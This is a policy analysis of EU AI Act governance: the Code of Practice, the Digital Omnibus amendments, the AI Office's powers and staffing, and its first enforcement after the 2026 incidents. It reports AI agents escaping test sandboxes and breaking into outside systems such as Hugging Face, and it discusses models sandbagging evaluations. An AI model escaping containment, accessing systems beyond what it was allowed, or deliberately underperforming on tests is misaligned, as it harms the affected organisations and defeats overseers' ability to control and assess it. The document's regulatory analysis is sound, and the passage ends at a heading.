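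Larkfield's evaluators find that the unprotected model gets into the test network in two of 20 attempts. With the safety margin, the company counts this as reaching the upper tier, so under its own Framework it cannot release the model as it is. It adds filters, limits the riskiest functions to vetted customers, and repeats the assessment. This time it judges the risk acceptable. Larkfield makes that decision alone, since the Code does not require the AI Office to approve a release.

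The Model Report is due by 1 June. Larkfield must use it to justify the release, list the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and provide the evaluation results, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also attach any available reports by the outside evaluators. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, Larkfield can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it explains its decision to go ahead in an interim report. Europeans could then use the model for up to three weeks before the Office has the complete evidence.

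On 10 September, Larkfield learns that attackers used the model to cause irreversible damage at a Portuguese electricity distributor. Larkfield's deadline for reporting this depends on the harm.

| What the model led to | Days to the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | 5 |
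| A person's death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 |

The first report must therefore reach the AI Office by 12 September. It covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model's part in it, what the company is doing in response, and what it recommends that the authorities do. An analysis of the root cause can follow later. Larkfield sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. If it resolves the incident on 1 November, the final report is due by 31 December. Larkfield probably also has to revise the Model Report, because an incident like this undermines the original case for release.

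The reporting period starts when the company knows, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. A company that monitors poorly can therefore learn of an incident late and still report on time, though signatories commit to checking sources such as police and media reports. The Code also does not require Larkfield to warn any government outside the EU, even if the same attackers could target a Canadian electricity company the next day.

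### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe, and Cohere from Canada. The others are AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 signatories in August 2025. The Commission's page does not explain the difference. Most of the 21 do not build models near the frontier, so the safety chapter matters in practice for only a few.

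xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach, as quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google signed everything but warned of unintended consequences from the Act. xAI must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

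Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta and xAI do accept some commitments, since both joined the voluntary White House plan of September 2026 (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed both the Code and the White House plan.

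### What changed in 2026

The July 2025 text of the Code is still current. The law firm BCLP notes that the AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years, which suggests a review by summer 2027. The experts who led the safety chapter had asked for regular reviews, with emergency updates in very rare cases.

So far, the Commission has added guidance to the Code. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the Code consistently, and it gave its view on marginal-risk clauses there. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the eighth commitment. The report explains the four roles a company has to fill: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and giving the board independent assurance. It also includes a detailed checklist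 for the first measure. Guidance like this can make companies' practices more alike without a new round of signatures, but companies still set the thresholds themselves.

### The Code as a text to offer other countries

The Code's leading drafters thought the safety chapter could be "a starting point for global standards". Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that it may shape what people around the world expect of frontier developers. The chapter has two advantages in a negotiation: it is far more specific than Article 55, and the largest American developers have already accepted it. In July 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had set out how its own work matches the Code. If Japan or Brazil adopted the same text, these developers would have little new to do. The G7's similar code of conduct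 for AI developers is not backed by a law like the AI Act.

The drafters wrote the Code's Safety and Security chapter for companies. Nearly every sentence of its commitments begins with what signatories will do, and none deals with how a government uses a Model Report, checks it or shares it with another government. A partner country that copied the chapter would have to write those rules itself. The Act's confidentiality rules would also stop the EU from simply giving the partner its own copies of the reports.

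The Code's provisions on redaction and security would trouble foreign governments more than they trouble the companies. Signatories may black out parts of a Model Report when national security laws that apply to them require it, so a decision by the US government could limit what the EU knows about an American model and what it can tell others. Each company sets its own security goal. It must plan for outside attackers comparable to a group of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but it chooses which other attackers to expect. The Code therefore contains no firm promise that models will be protected from theft by a foreign intelligence service. Security duties also lapse for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download, so they cover fewer models as open ones improve.

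The Commission has answered doubts about the Code by saying that the people affected helped to write it. In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs. That explains why companies signed, but it does little to show outsiders whether the companies' models are safe. The law provides a better answer, because adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office therefore does not have to accept a company's threshold or its results, and since August 2026 it can demand the underlying documents and test the model itself.

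Critics respond that the AI Office's power to inspect is not enough. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the Office has little control over the definitions it enforces, and that providers do not have to disclose decisions such as when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make those choices visible without dictating them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders that goes further. Its signatories, who include The Future Society and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

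The critics have the stronger case when it comes to other countries. A European official may be able to settle doubts about a company's threshold by reading the company's file, but a Japanese official could only trust the company and a small office in Brussels. Martino Lena's taxonomy would help foreign governments compare companies' choices without seeing any secrets.

The Code's incident reporting rules are the easiest for other countries to adopt. The deadlines are set in days and do not depend on a threshold that the company chose, and any government could copy them and have companies report to its own regulator. But the EU could not yet promise these deadlines for every provider. Google and xAI have committed to a two-day deadline, while Meta is bound only by the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay". The Commission could narrow that gap by announcing that it will interpret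 the phrase in line with the Code's deadlines for all providers.

Shared thresholds would be much harder to establish. The Code leaves each company to set its own, so governments that wanted even one shared threshold, say for help with biological weapons, would have to agree on it among themselves.

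## The Digital Omnibus and the pressure to weaken the rules

The Digital Omnibus on AI is the first substantial amendment of the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of a larger package to simplify EU digital law. It entered into force eight months later, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Foreign governments can see from it which AI rules the EU changes under pressure and which it leaves alone.

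### From "no pause" to a postponement

Before the duties for general-purpose models took effect, some member states already wanted a delay. According to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*, Poland suggested a pause at a ministers' meeting in June 2025, and the Czech Republic asked for at least two years. Companies including Airbus and the French developer Mistral AI then sent the Commission an open letter with the subject line "Stop the Clock". According to RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*, they wanted a two-year halt to the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, whose duties were due to start in August 2025.

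The Commission refused, and its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 4 July 2025 that "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period", adding that the deadlines were set in law. Five days later 43 associations, including the digital rights network EDRi and the consumer organisation BEUC, urged the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament (MEP), could accept a delay but feared that a long one would deprive the Act of the momentum it needed to work.

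The duties for general-purpose models started on time in August. On 19 November, four and a half months after Regnier's statement, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Baker Botts' *The EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* explains that the duties for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as software for sorting job applicants, would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that the necessary technical standards were available. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) gives the longest possible delay as 16 months.

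Parliament preferred fixed dates, so that companies would know when to be ready. It adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and also called for a ban on "nudifier" apps, which turn photographs of real people into nude images. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May. PubAffairs Bruxelles reported at the time that they intended to adopt it before 2 August, because the original high-risk rules would otherwise take effect on that date.

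Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). That was 146 fewer votes in favour than in March. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*, describes growing divisions behind the majority. The right-wing Patriots for Europe group refused to support the compromise, many French liberals abstained, and French Socialists voted against it in the decisive vote. The Council approved the law on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July.

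### Why lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules

The official explanation for the delay is mainly that technical standards were not ready. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, among other things, but it does not say how accurate a particular medical device must be or how its maker should test it. European standards bodies are supposed to supply that detail. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reported that the full set of standards might not be ready before December 2026, four months after the requirements were due to take effect. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities and testing bodies that would apply the rules. The European Union concluded in the amendment's preamble that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without justification.

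In *Agreement reached* (2026), negotiators for the centre-right EPP Group, Parliament's largest, presented the deal more broadly, as a way to cut red tape and help European companies build AI. Axel Voss called it a "regulatory pause".

The missing standards do not fully explain the length of the delay. Under the Commission's proposal, the duties for job-application software would have started in June 2027 if the standards had arrived in December 2026 and the Commission had confirmed them at once. Lawmakers instead adopted 2 December 2027, the latest date the proposal allowed. This gave companies up to six months more than the standards alone required, although further delays to the standards could use up some of that time.

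The same argument could have applied to general-purpose models, which also lack a harmonised standard, if the Code of Practice had not given companies a recognised way to show compliance from the start. If the Code lost its signatories or its credibility, opponents of the model rules could make the case for delay that succeeded with the high-risk rules.

### What changed and what stayed the same

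| Rule | Before the Omnibus | Now |
|---|---|---|
| **Postponed** | | |
| High-risk systems by use, such as recruitment software | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products such as medical devices and toys | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
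| National "sandboxes", where companies test new AI under supervision | By 2 August 2026 | By 2 August 2027 |
| **Loosened** | | |
| AI training for staff | Companies had to ensure sufficient knowledge | Companies must take measures to support it |
| AI in machinery | AI Act applied directly | Machinery law applies, with AI requirements to follow by August 2028 |
| **Added** | | |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No explicit ban | Ban in force since 2 December 2026 |
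| AI systems built on a company's own model | AI Office supervised them if one provider made both | AI Office alone supervises them, including where two companies in a group made them |
| **Unchanged** | | |
| Duties of model providers | From 2 August 2025 | Same |
| Fines and other enforcement against model providers | From 2 August 2026 | Same |
| Deadline for older models | 2 August 2027 | Same |

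The amendment loosened some rules, but it also banned nudifier apps. This covers apps built for that purpose, as well as general image generators that can foreseeably produce nudified images if their providers have not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The ban took effect within nine months of Parliament's vote for it in March 2026, which shows that the EU can add AI duties quickly when most parties want them.

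The wider supervision matters more for international commitments. A single company often makes both a chatbot and the model inside it, and the AI Office can now supervise both. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some areas, such as policing, border control and banking. If the AI Office finds that one of these systems breaks the rules, it must publish the decision, including the company's name and any penalty, so officials in other countries could read it without asking Brussels for a confidential file. The amendment entitles the Office to "adequate resources" for the work but does not say how many staff that means.

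The Omnibus made one change in the chapter on models. The Commission could previously approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a binding legal measure. Now it only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The reason given in the preamble is that codes have limited legal effect anyway. Companies lose little by this, but the Commission can no longer use an implementing act to give the Code firmer legal status before offering it to other countries as a model.

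### American pressure

On 23 July 2026, ten days before it could start fining model providers, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. The total consists of €460 million for favouring Google's own services in search results and €430 million for restricting how app developers direct customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

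President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". He announced an immediate investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to impose tariffs in response to trade practices it judges unfair. DW reports that Trump has relied on such investigations since the Supreme Court ruled that he had exceeded his powers with his near-global tariffs of 2025. Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026) that the Commission's actions endangered the trade deal the two sides had reached at Turnberry in Scotland, and that real dialogue was possible only during a "ceasefire".

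None of this was directed at the AI Act by name. Greer's statement is a complaint about the Digital Markets Act, and The Next Web's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* reports a congressional letter about that law and the Digital Services Act, which covers online content. The Section 301 findings that USTR (2026) announced in November, against 14 economies, concern excess manufacturing capacity. Trump's threat cannot explain the Omnibus, which the EU had signed two weeks earlier.

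But Trump's complaint about large European fines on American technology companies could easily extend to the AI Act, because most developers of the most capable models are American. A company with €300 billion in annual turnover could face a fine under the Act of up to €9 billion, about ten times what Google was fined in July. The Commission knows that its first large fine under the Act may bring a threat of tariffs on European cars or wine, and it would have to weigh punishing a breach of AI rules against the interests of exporters outside the AI industry.

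### The split in Parliament and the lost liability law

MEPs broadly agree that Europe needs international rules for AI but disagree about its rules at home. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes their debate on both questions on 22 October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who had helped negotiate the Omnibus, said that Greens and Socialists lived on a "different planet" if they wanted more regulation while European developers fell behind. In her view, if Europe wants to shape global rules, it must also lead in building AI. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, replied that reports of AI agents escaping their test environments and of models becoming better at hacking were reasons for stronger safeguards.

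The two camps disagree less about international rules. Voss, who had welcomed the regulatory pause in May, proposed an international inspection regime in the October debate, with mandatory tests before release, incident reports and liability for harm. Wanting less paperwork for European manufacturers is compatible with wanting more control over the most dangerous models, and the Omnibus roughly takes that approach. But a foreign negotiator might reasonably ask why the EU would accept liability rules in a treaty after failing to agree on liability rules of its own.

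The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation, but withdrew it in 2025. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament in October that the Commission had supported the directive, but that member states were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already address some of the same issues.

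Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, considers fines insufficient because they punish a company without paying the victim. Someone harmed by an autonomous system may also struggle to prove who was at fault and what caused the damage. The directive would have helped most with these problems of proof. Without it, the EU has little to offer a partner that wants compensation for cross-border harm. It can promise that the Commission may fine the provider, but a Canadian company that lost its data in an attack would have to seek compensation elsewhere.

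### Whether anyone plans to reopen the model rules

The industry letter of July 2025 asked for exactly that, but the Commission's proposal four months later left the model duties unchanged. No one appears to have formally proposed reopening them since. The disputes that Soares reports from October 2026 concern liability and the Data Omnibus, a separate part of the simplification package. The Council had adopted its position on that part the day before the debate. Some of its proposals would make it easier to train AI on personal data. That would change what European privacy law allows model providers to do, but not their duties under the AI Act.

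The model rules can also become weaker without any amendment. The Commission can raise the computing threshold by delegated act, revise its guidelines, or not open cases. These attract less attention than a new law, and a partner government that watched only the text of the Act would miss them.

### Did the model rules prove firm?

Supporters of the regime can point out that the EU started the model duties on schedule, even though companies had asked it to suspend them. Enforcement powers followed a year later, also on schedule and during a trade dispute, and the Omnibus gave the AI Office more to supervise. On this view, lawmakers postponed only the rules that companies could not yet follow.

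The less flattering reading is that the Commission yielded to political pressure. In July 2025 it ruled out any pause, then proposed one within five months. Mukherjee and Meijer (2025), in *Commission proposes delay to AI Act to 2027 in 'digital Omnibus' proposal*, linked the change to objections from large technology companies. The standards really were late, so the EU had a legitimate reason as well as a political one, and an outsider cannot tell which counted for more. The distinction may not matter much to a government that wants to rely on European rules, because the next rules to come under pressure will probably also have some practical difficulty that could justify a delay.

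I find the second reading more useful for predicting what the EU will do, but the model rules survived in conditions that favoured them. They apply to few companies, several of which, including Google and OpenAI, had already signed the Code, and by August 2026 no provider had paid a fine under them. The high-risk rules would have imposed costs on thousands of European firms, including manufacturers with influence in every capital. The survival of the model rules is therefore weak evidence that they would withstand strong opposition. It would be better evidence if the Commission imposed a large fine on an American developer and upheld it after Washington had threatened to retaliate.

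### What a treaty would change

The EU changed the dates in the AI Act without asking any other country, because it had not promised those dates to anyone outside the EU. It would lose that freedom for any duties it put in a treaty.

Suppose the EU, Japan and Canada agreed in a treaty to require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents within five days. A few years later, European companies complain, and the Commission proposes extending the deadline to 30 days. Parliament and the Council could still pass the amendment, but it would conflict with the treaty. The Court of Justice has long held that the EU's international agreements take precedence over its ordinary legislation. Courts would have to interpret the new rule in line with the treaty as far as possible. If they couldn't, the Court of Justice could strike the rule down, though it normally does so only where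 the treaty provision is clear, precise and unconditional. Japan and Canada could also use any dispute settlement procedure in the treaty.

To get its 30 days lawfully, the EU would have to persuade both partners to amend the treaty, or withdraw from it. Withdrawal is slow and visible. The EU left the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments, in June 2025, a year after giving notice, and that treaty still protects existing investments for 20 years after the exit.

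This protection has a drawback. If the EU had written its high-risk dates into a treaty in 2024, it would have had to either enforce rules in August 2026 that companies had no agreed way to follow or breach the treaty. Negotiators would do better to choose duties, such as incident reporting, that already work in practice and do not depend on unfinished standards. They could leave detailed testing methods to an annex that the parties can update together.

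A treaty also cannot make the Commission enforce the rules. The five-day deadline would still apply even if the AI Office never checked whether companies met it, and partners would learn of the lapse only if the treaty required the EU to report on its enforcement.

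## The AI Office's powers and staff

A government that signed a treaty with the EU would want to know how the AI Office could learn that a company had missed a deadline, and what would happen next. The Commission can request documents, test models, issue orders and impose fines, and the AI Office handles most of this enforcement.

### Demanding documents

*Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documents providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, along with anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. A company may reply through its lawyers, but it remains responsible for what they send. The Commission first used this power in late August 2026, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

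Under Article 91, the Commission could request training logs, bills for computing time or emails about a release decision, but only from the provider. It cannot use the article to request information from the cloud company that rented out the chips, even though that company's records could confirm or contradict the provider's answers.

### Testing a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for evaluating a model. The AI Office may test whether the model's provider complies with the Act, but only if the documents it has obtained are insufficient. It may also investigate the systemic risks of a model in the top tier, and need not request documents first. In both cases it must consult the AI Board.

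The Commission can ask for access through an API, which lets software send questions to a model and receive its answers, or through other technical means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that officials can ask for the model's parameters, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and a way to inspect and change the system's internal state while they use it. They can have as much access as the company's own employees. The provider must also remove technical limits that would interfere with a proper test.

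The Commission can require a company to switch off logs that would record Commission officials' activity, because the company could otherwise read the test questions and train the next version of its model to pass them.

These detailed rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Few regulators have a legal right to inspect an AI model this closely.

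### Orders and binding promises

Article 93 of the AI Act sets different conditions for the orders the European Commission can give. The Commission can order a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54 whenever that is necessary and appropriate. To order safeguards against a systemic risk, it must first have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it, and the article sets no further condition for these measures. As written, the article therefore requires less groundwork for a ban than for safeguards. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a ban, because EU law requires such measures to be proportionate. A ban also does little about copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

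In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and initial evidence of an infringement. A company that received such an order might argue in court that an implementing regulation cannot create a power the Act does not contain. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict sales.

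Before the AI Office demands a measure, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers safeguards during that dialogue, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

Larkfield is the imaginary Californian company in our example. Attackers used its model against a Portuguese electricity distributor. If the AI Office tested the model and found a serious cyber risk, it could invite Larkfield to a structured dialogue. Larkfield could offer to restrict the riskiest functions to vetted customers in Europe and to have outsiders retest every update. If the Commission accepted the offer in a decision, Larkfield would avoid an order and a formal finding that it broke the law, and the Commission would get an enforceable promise without a long case. Christoph compares this to EU competition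 law, where companies often settle investigations this way.

If Larkfield later broke its promise, the Commission could reopen any proceedings it had closed. Article 101 does not list a broken promise among the grounds for a fine, so the Commission would probably have to base any fine on the original infringement.

Under Article 93, the Commission can make a company's commitments binding only if the company offers them in a structured dialogue. The AI Office prefers informal technical compliance dialogues, and the Commission cannot use Article 93 to enforce a company's promise of better safeguards made there.

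### Fines

Commentators give different figures for a company that refuses a request. Christoph puts the maximum at 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million. The text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page has a single ceiling of 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It covers providers that intentionally or negligently

- break the relevant rules of the Act,
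- ignore a request for information or answer it falsely,
- fail to carry out a measure under Article 93, or
- refuse access for an evaluation.

The lower figure matches Article 99's ceiling on fines for misleading national authorities and may come from there. For the largest developers, the two ceilings differ by billions of euros. The single ceiling is better because a company with something serious to hide would otherwise have a reason to withhold the evidence and pay the smaller fine.

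Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The company can appeal a fine to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to act. Formal steps such as a request for information restart that period, up to a limit of about ten years, plus any time the case spends in court. A large company would almost certainly appeal, so the first big fine could remain unsettled for years.

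### The Scientific Panel and outside evaluators

Under the Act, a Scientific Panel of independent experts also helps the AI Office. The Commission appointed its 60 members in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. They serve renewable 24-month terms, and most of them work in academia. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Members from outside the EU include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

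The panel's main tool is the qualified alert. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, it can send one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk tier. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) gives the voting threshold as a simple majority of members, or 31 of the 60. The alert must include facts and reasons, and the Commission can then decide whether to use its powers.

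The panel can also ask the AI Office to obtain information from a company. At least a third of the panel's members, 20 of the 60, must approve the request (Springlex's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office*). The Office normally decides within two weeks and can refuse if it gives reasons. Less formally, the panel contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026.

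For tests under Article 92, the Commission can appoint panel members directly or choose other experts through an open call. It must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. This requirement may make qualified experts harder to find, because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. The rule does not exclude such experts automatically, and the company under investigation can object to an appointment.

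Companies also hire their own external evaluators under the Code of Practice. The AI Office wants to score these evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 (European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). The scores would help the Office decide how much weight to give a report the company paid for.

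### Complaints and whistleblowers

Businesses that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider under Article 89. If the Commission opens proceedings after such a complaint, it must hear the business before dropping the case. Ordinary people can complain to national authorities under Article 85, but those authorities mainly supervise AI systems rather than the models inside them.

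Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. In September 2026 Forkast reported that the AI Office had launched a tool for complaints and whistleblowers. The tool could be one of the Office's best sources of information, since employees know which tests their company skipped. But most employees of the leading developers work in the United States, where the EU's protections would probably do little for an engineer fired for reporting a breach.

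### Staff and money

In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams. The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team 38. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the safety team. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the team had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

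The two teams most involved in supervising general-purpose models have 72 people, and the compliance team also has other parts of the Act to look after. If ten companies build frontier models, the safety team has fewer than four people for each. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for 2027, subject to the EU's budget negotiations. Even if all of them went to these two teams, they would have 110 people. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for this supervision by 2030.

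Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. She wants them to concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models and not wait for a major accident. That is sensible for so small a team, but companies just above the computing threshold could then go for years without a serious inspection.

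Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compares the Office with the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and at least two AI Office staff have moved there. But the institute is not a regulator and relies on companies to give it access voluntarily, whereas the EU has the legal right to demand access.

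### How the Digital Services Act began

The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, which the Commission also enforces itself against the largest online platforms. Its main obligations began to apply to them in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. It issued no fines in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission demanding information and publishing preliminary findings.

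The Commission issued the first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million almost two years after opening the case. That case concerned things officials could largely see from outside, such as the blue checkmarks X sold to users and its advertising database. A case about whether a developer tested properly for biological risks would depend on files and experiments inside the company and could easily take longer.

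The Digital Services Act team also had more staff than the AI Office and could draw on years of competition enforcement. The largest platforms pay an annual fee towards their supervision, whereas the AI Office depends on the EU budget. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can inspect a platform's premises, but Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act contain no equivalent power.

The Commission can now enforce both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act against ChatGPT because it has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 percent of turnover, but it does not regulate how companies build or train their models. Uuk summarises a proposal by Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, for the two enforcement teams to connect their risk assessments.

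### What the Office can check and what it takes on trust

| Claim by the company | What the AI Office can check | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The documentation is complete | It can read the files and compare them with each other | That the files describe what really happened |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | It can question the model itself | That the model behaves the same way outside the test |
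| The model has a certain number of parameters | It can count them, if it asks for the weights | Almost nothing |
| Training used a certain amount of compute | It can demand logs and bills | That the company's records are genuine and complete |
| The company's safety tests found no serious risk | It can repeat the tests on the same version | That the company reported the tests that went badly |
| There have been no serious incidents | It can look at press reports and complaints | That nobody kept an incident quiet |

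Training compute is the most awkward item, because the systemic-risk presumption depends on it. Suppose the provider of the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier estimate, which needed 3.6 × 10^25 operations, declares only 4 trillion training tokens instead of the true 15 trillion:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24

The declared figure is just below 10^25. Officials with the weights could confirm the number of parameters, but they could not determine the number of training tokens from the finished model. If the model performed far better than the declared figure suggested, they would have reason for suspicion, though a better training method could produce the same result. To settle the matter, they would need the data centre's records, which Article 91 lets them obtain only through the company.

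Tests are easier to check, because the Office can run its own. But a model may deliberately perform badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging. The Future of Life Institute (2026) cites a test of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. METR described its setup as "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and had little access to information that would have helped it interpret the results. Outside evaluators can usually only send questions to a model and read the answers. The AI Office can demand much deeper access, which would let it look for signs of sandbagging inside the model. It would need staff who know how to do that, and they are scarce everywhere.

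The open letter that asked EU leaders for the capacity to verify such claims also called for the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines (Uuk). The signatories had good reason to link these requests, because the AI Office will learn how far it can trust companies' declarations only by testing some of them.

### Why another government would care

The Commission, unlike Japan or Canada, can use European law to order an American developer to hand over its model's weights. If the AI Office found that a model could help attackers disable power grids, every country where people use the model would benefit from knowing. Christoph similarly argues that regulators elsewhere could build on the information the Office collects if it is useful and portable.

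The Act's confidentiality rules limit what the EU could share with partners, and they also bind the experts it appoints. Article 101 requires the Commission to inform the AI Board about fines "as appropriate" but does not require it to publish them. The Commission would very likely announce a large fine anyway, but a partner could not count on hearing about a warning, a quiet settlement or a test that found nothing.

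The EU could still commit to testing a certain number of frontier models each year and publishing how many it tested, for which risks, and whether it ordered any changes. Another government could check this information without seeing confidential files. The number of models would have to be small at first, because thorough tests take skilled people weeks and the Commission does not yet know whether it will get its 38 new posts.

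## The first enforcement: information requests after the 2026 agent incidents

In the summer of 2026 it came to light that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. An agent is a model that works through a multi-step task on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The incidents were the first hard case for the powers the Commission had held since 2 August. By early December it had sent both companies formal questions but had not announced formal proceedings or a fine. Lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

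### The two incidents

In July OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. The models exploited weaknesses in that environment to get out, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI later disclosed that more than 700 agents had escaped its internal controls. They ran code on 41 of the machines behind Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private code repositories. On 1 October OpenAI said it had told more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems. OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), attributed the "broadest confirmed role" to a research model that the company used only internally.

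Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during hacking tests run with a partner company. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the partner, which left the models connected to the internet when they should have been offline. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model used for internal testing. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July and informed the partner and the three organisations four days later.

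Google reported a similar incident in September. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise.

### How the Commission found out

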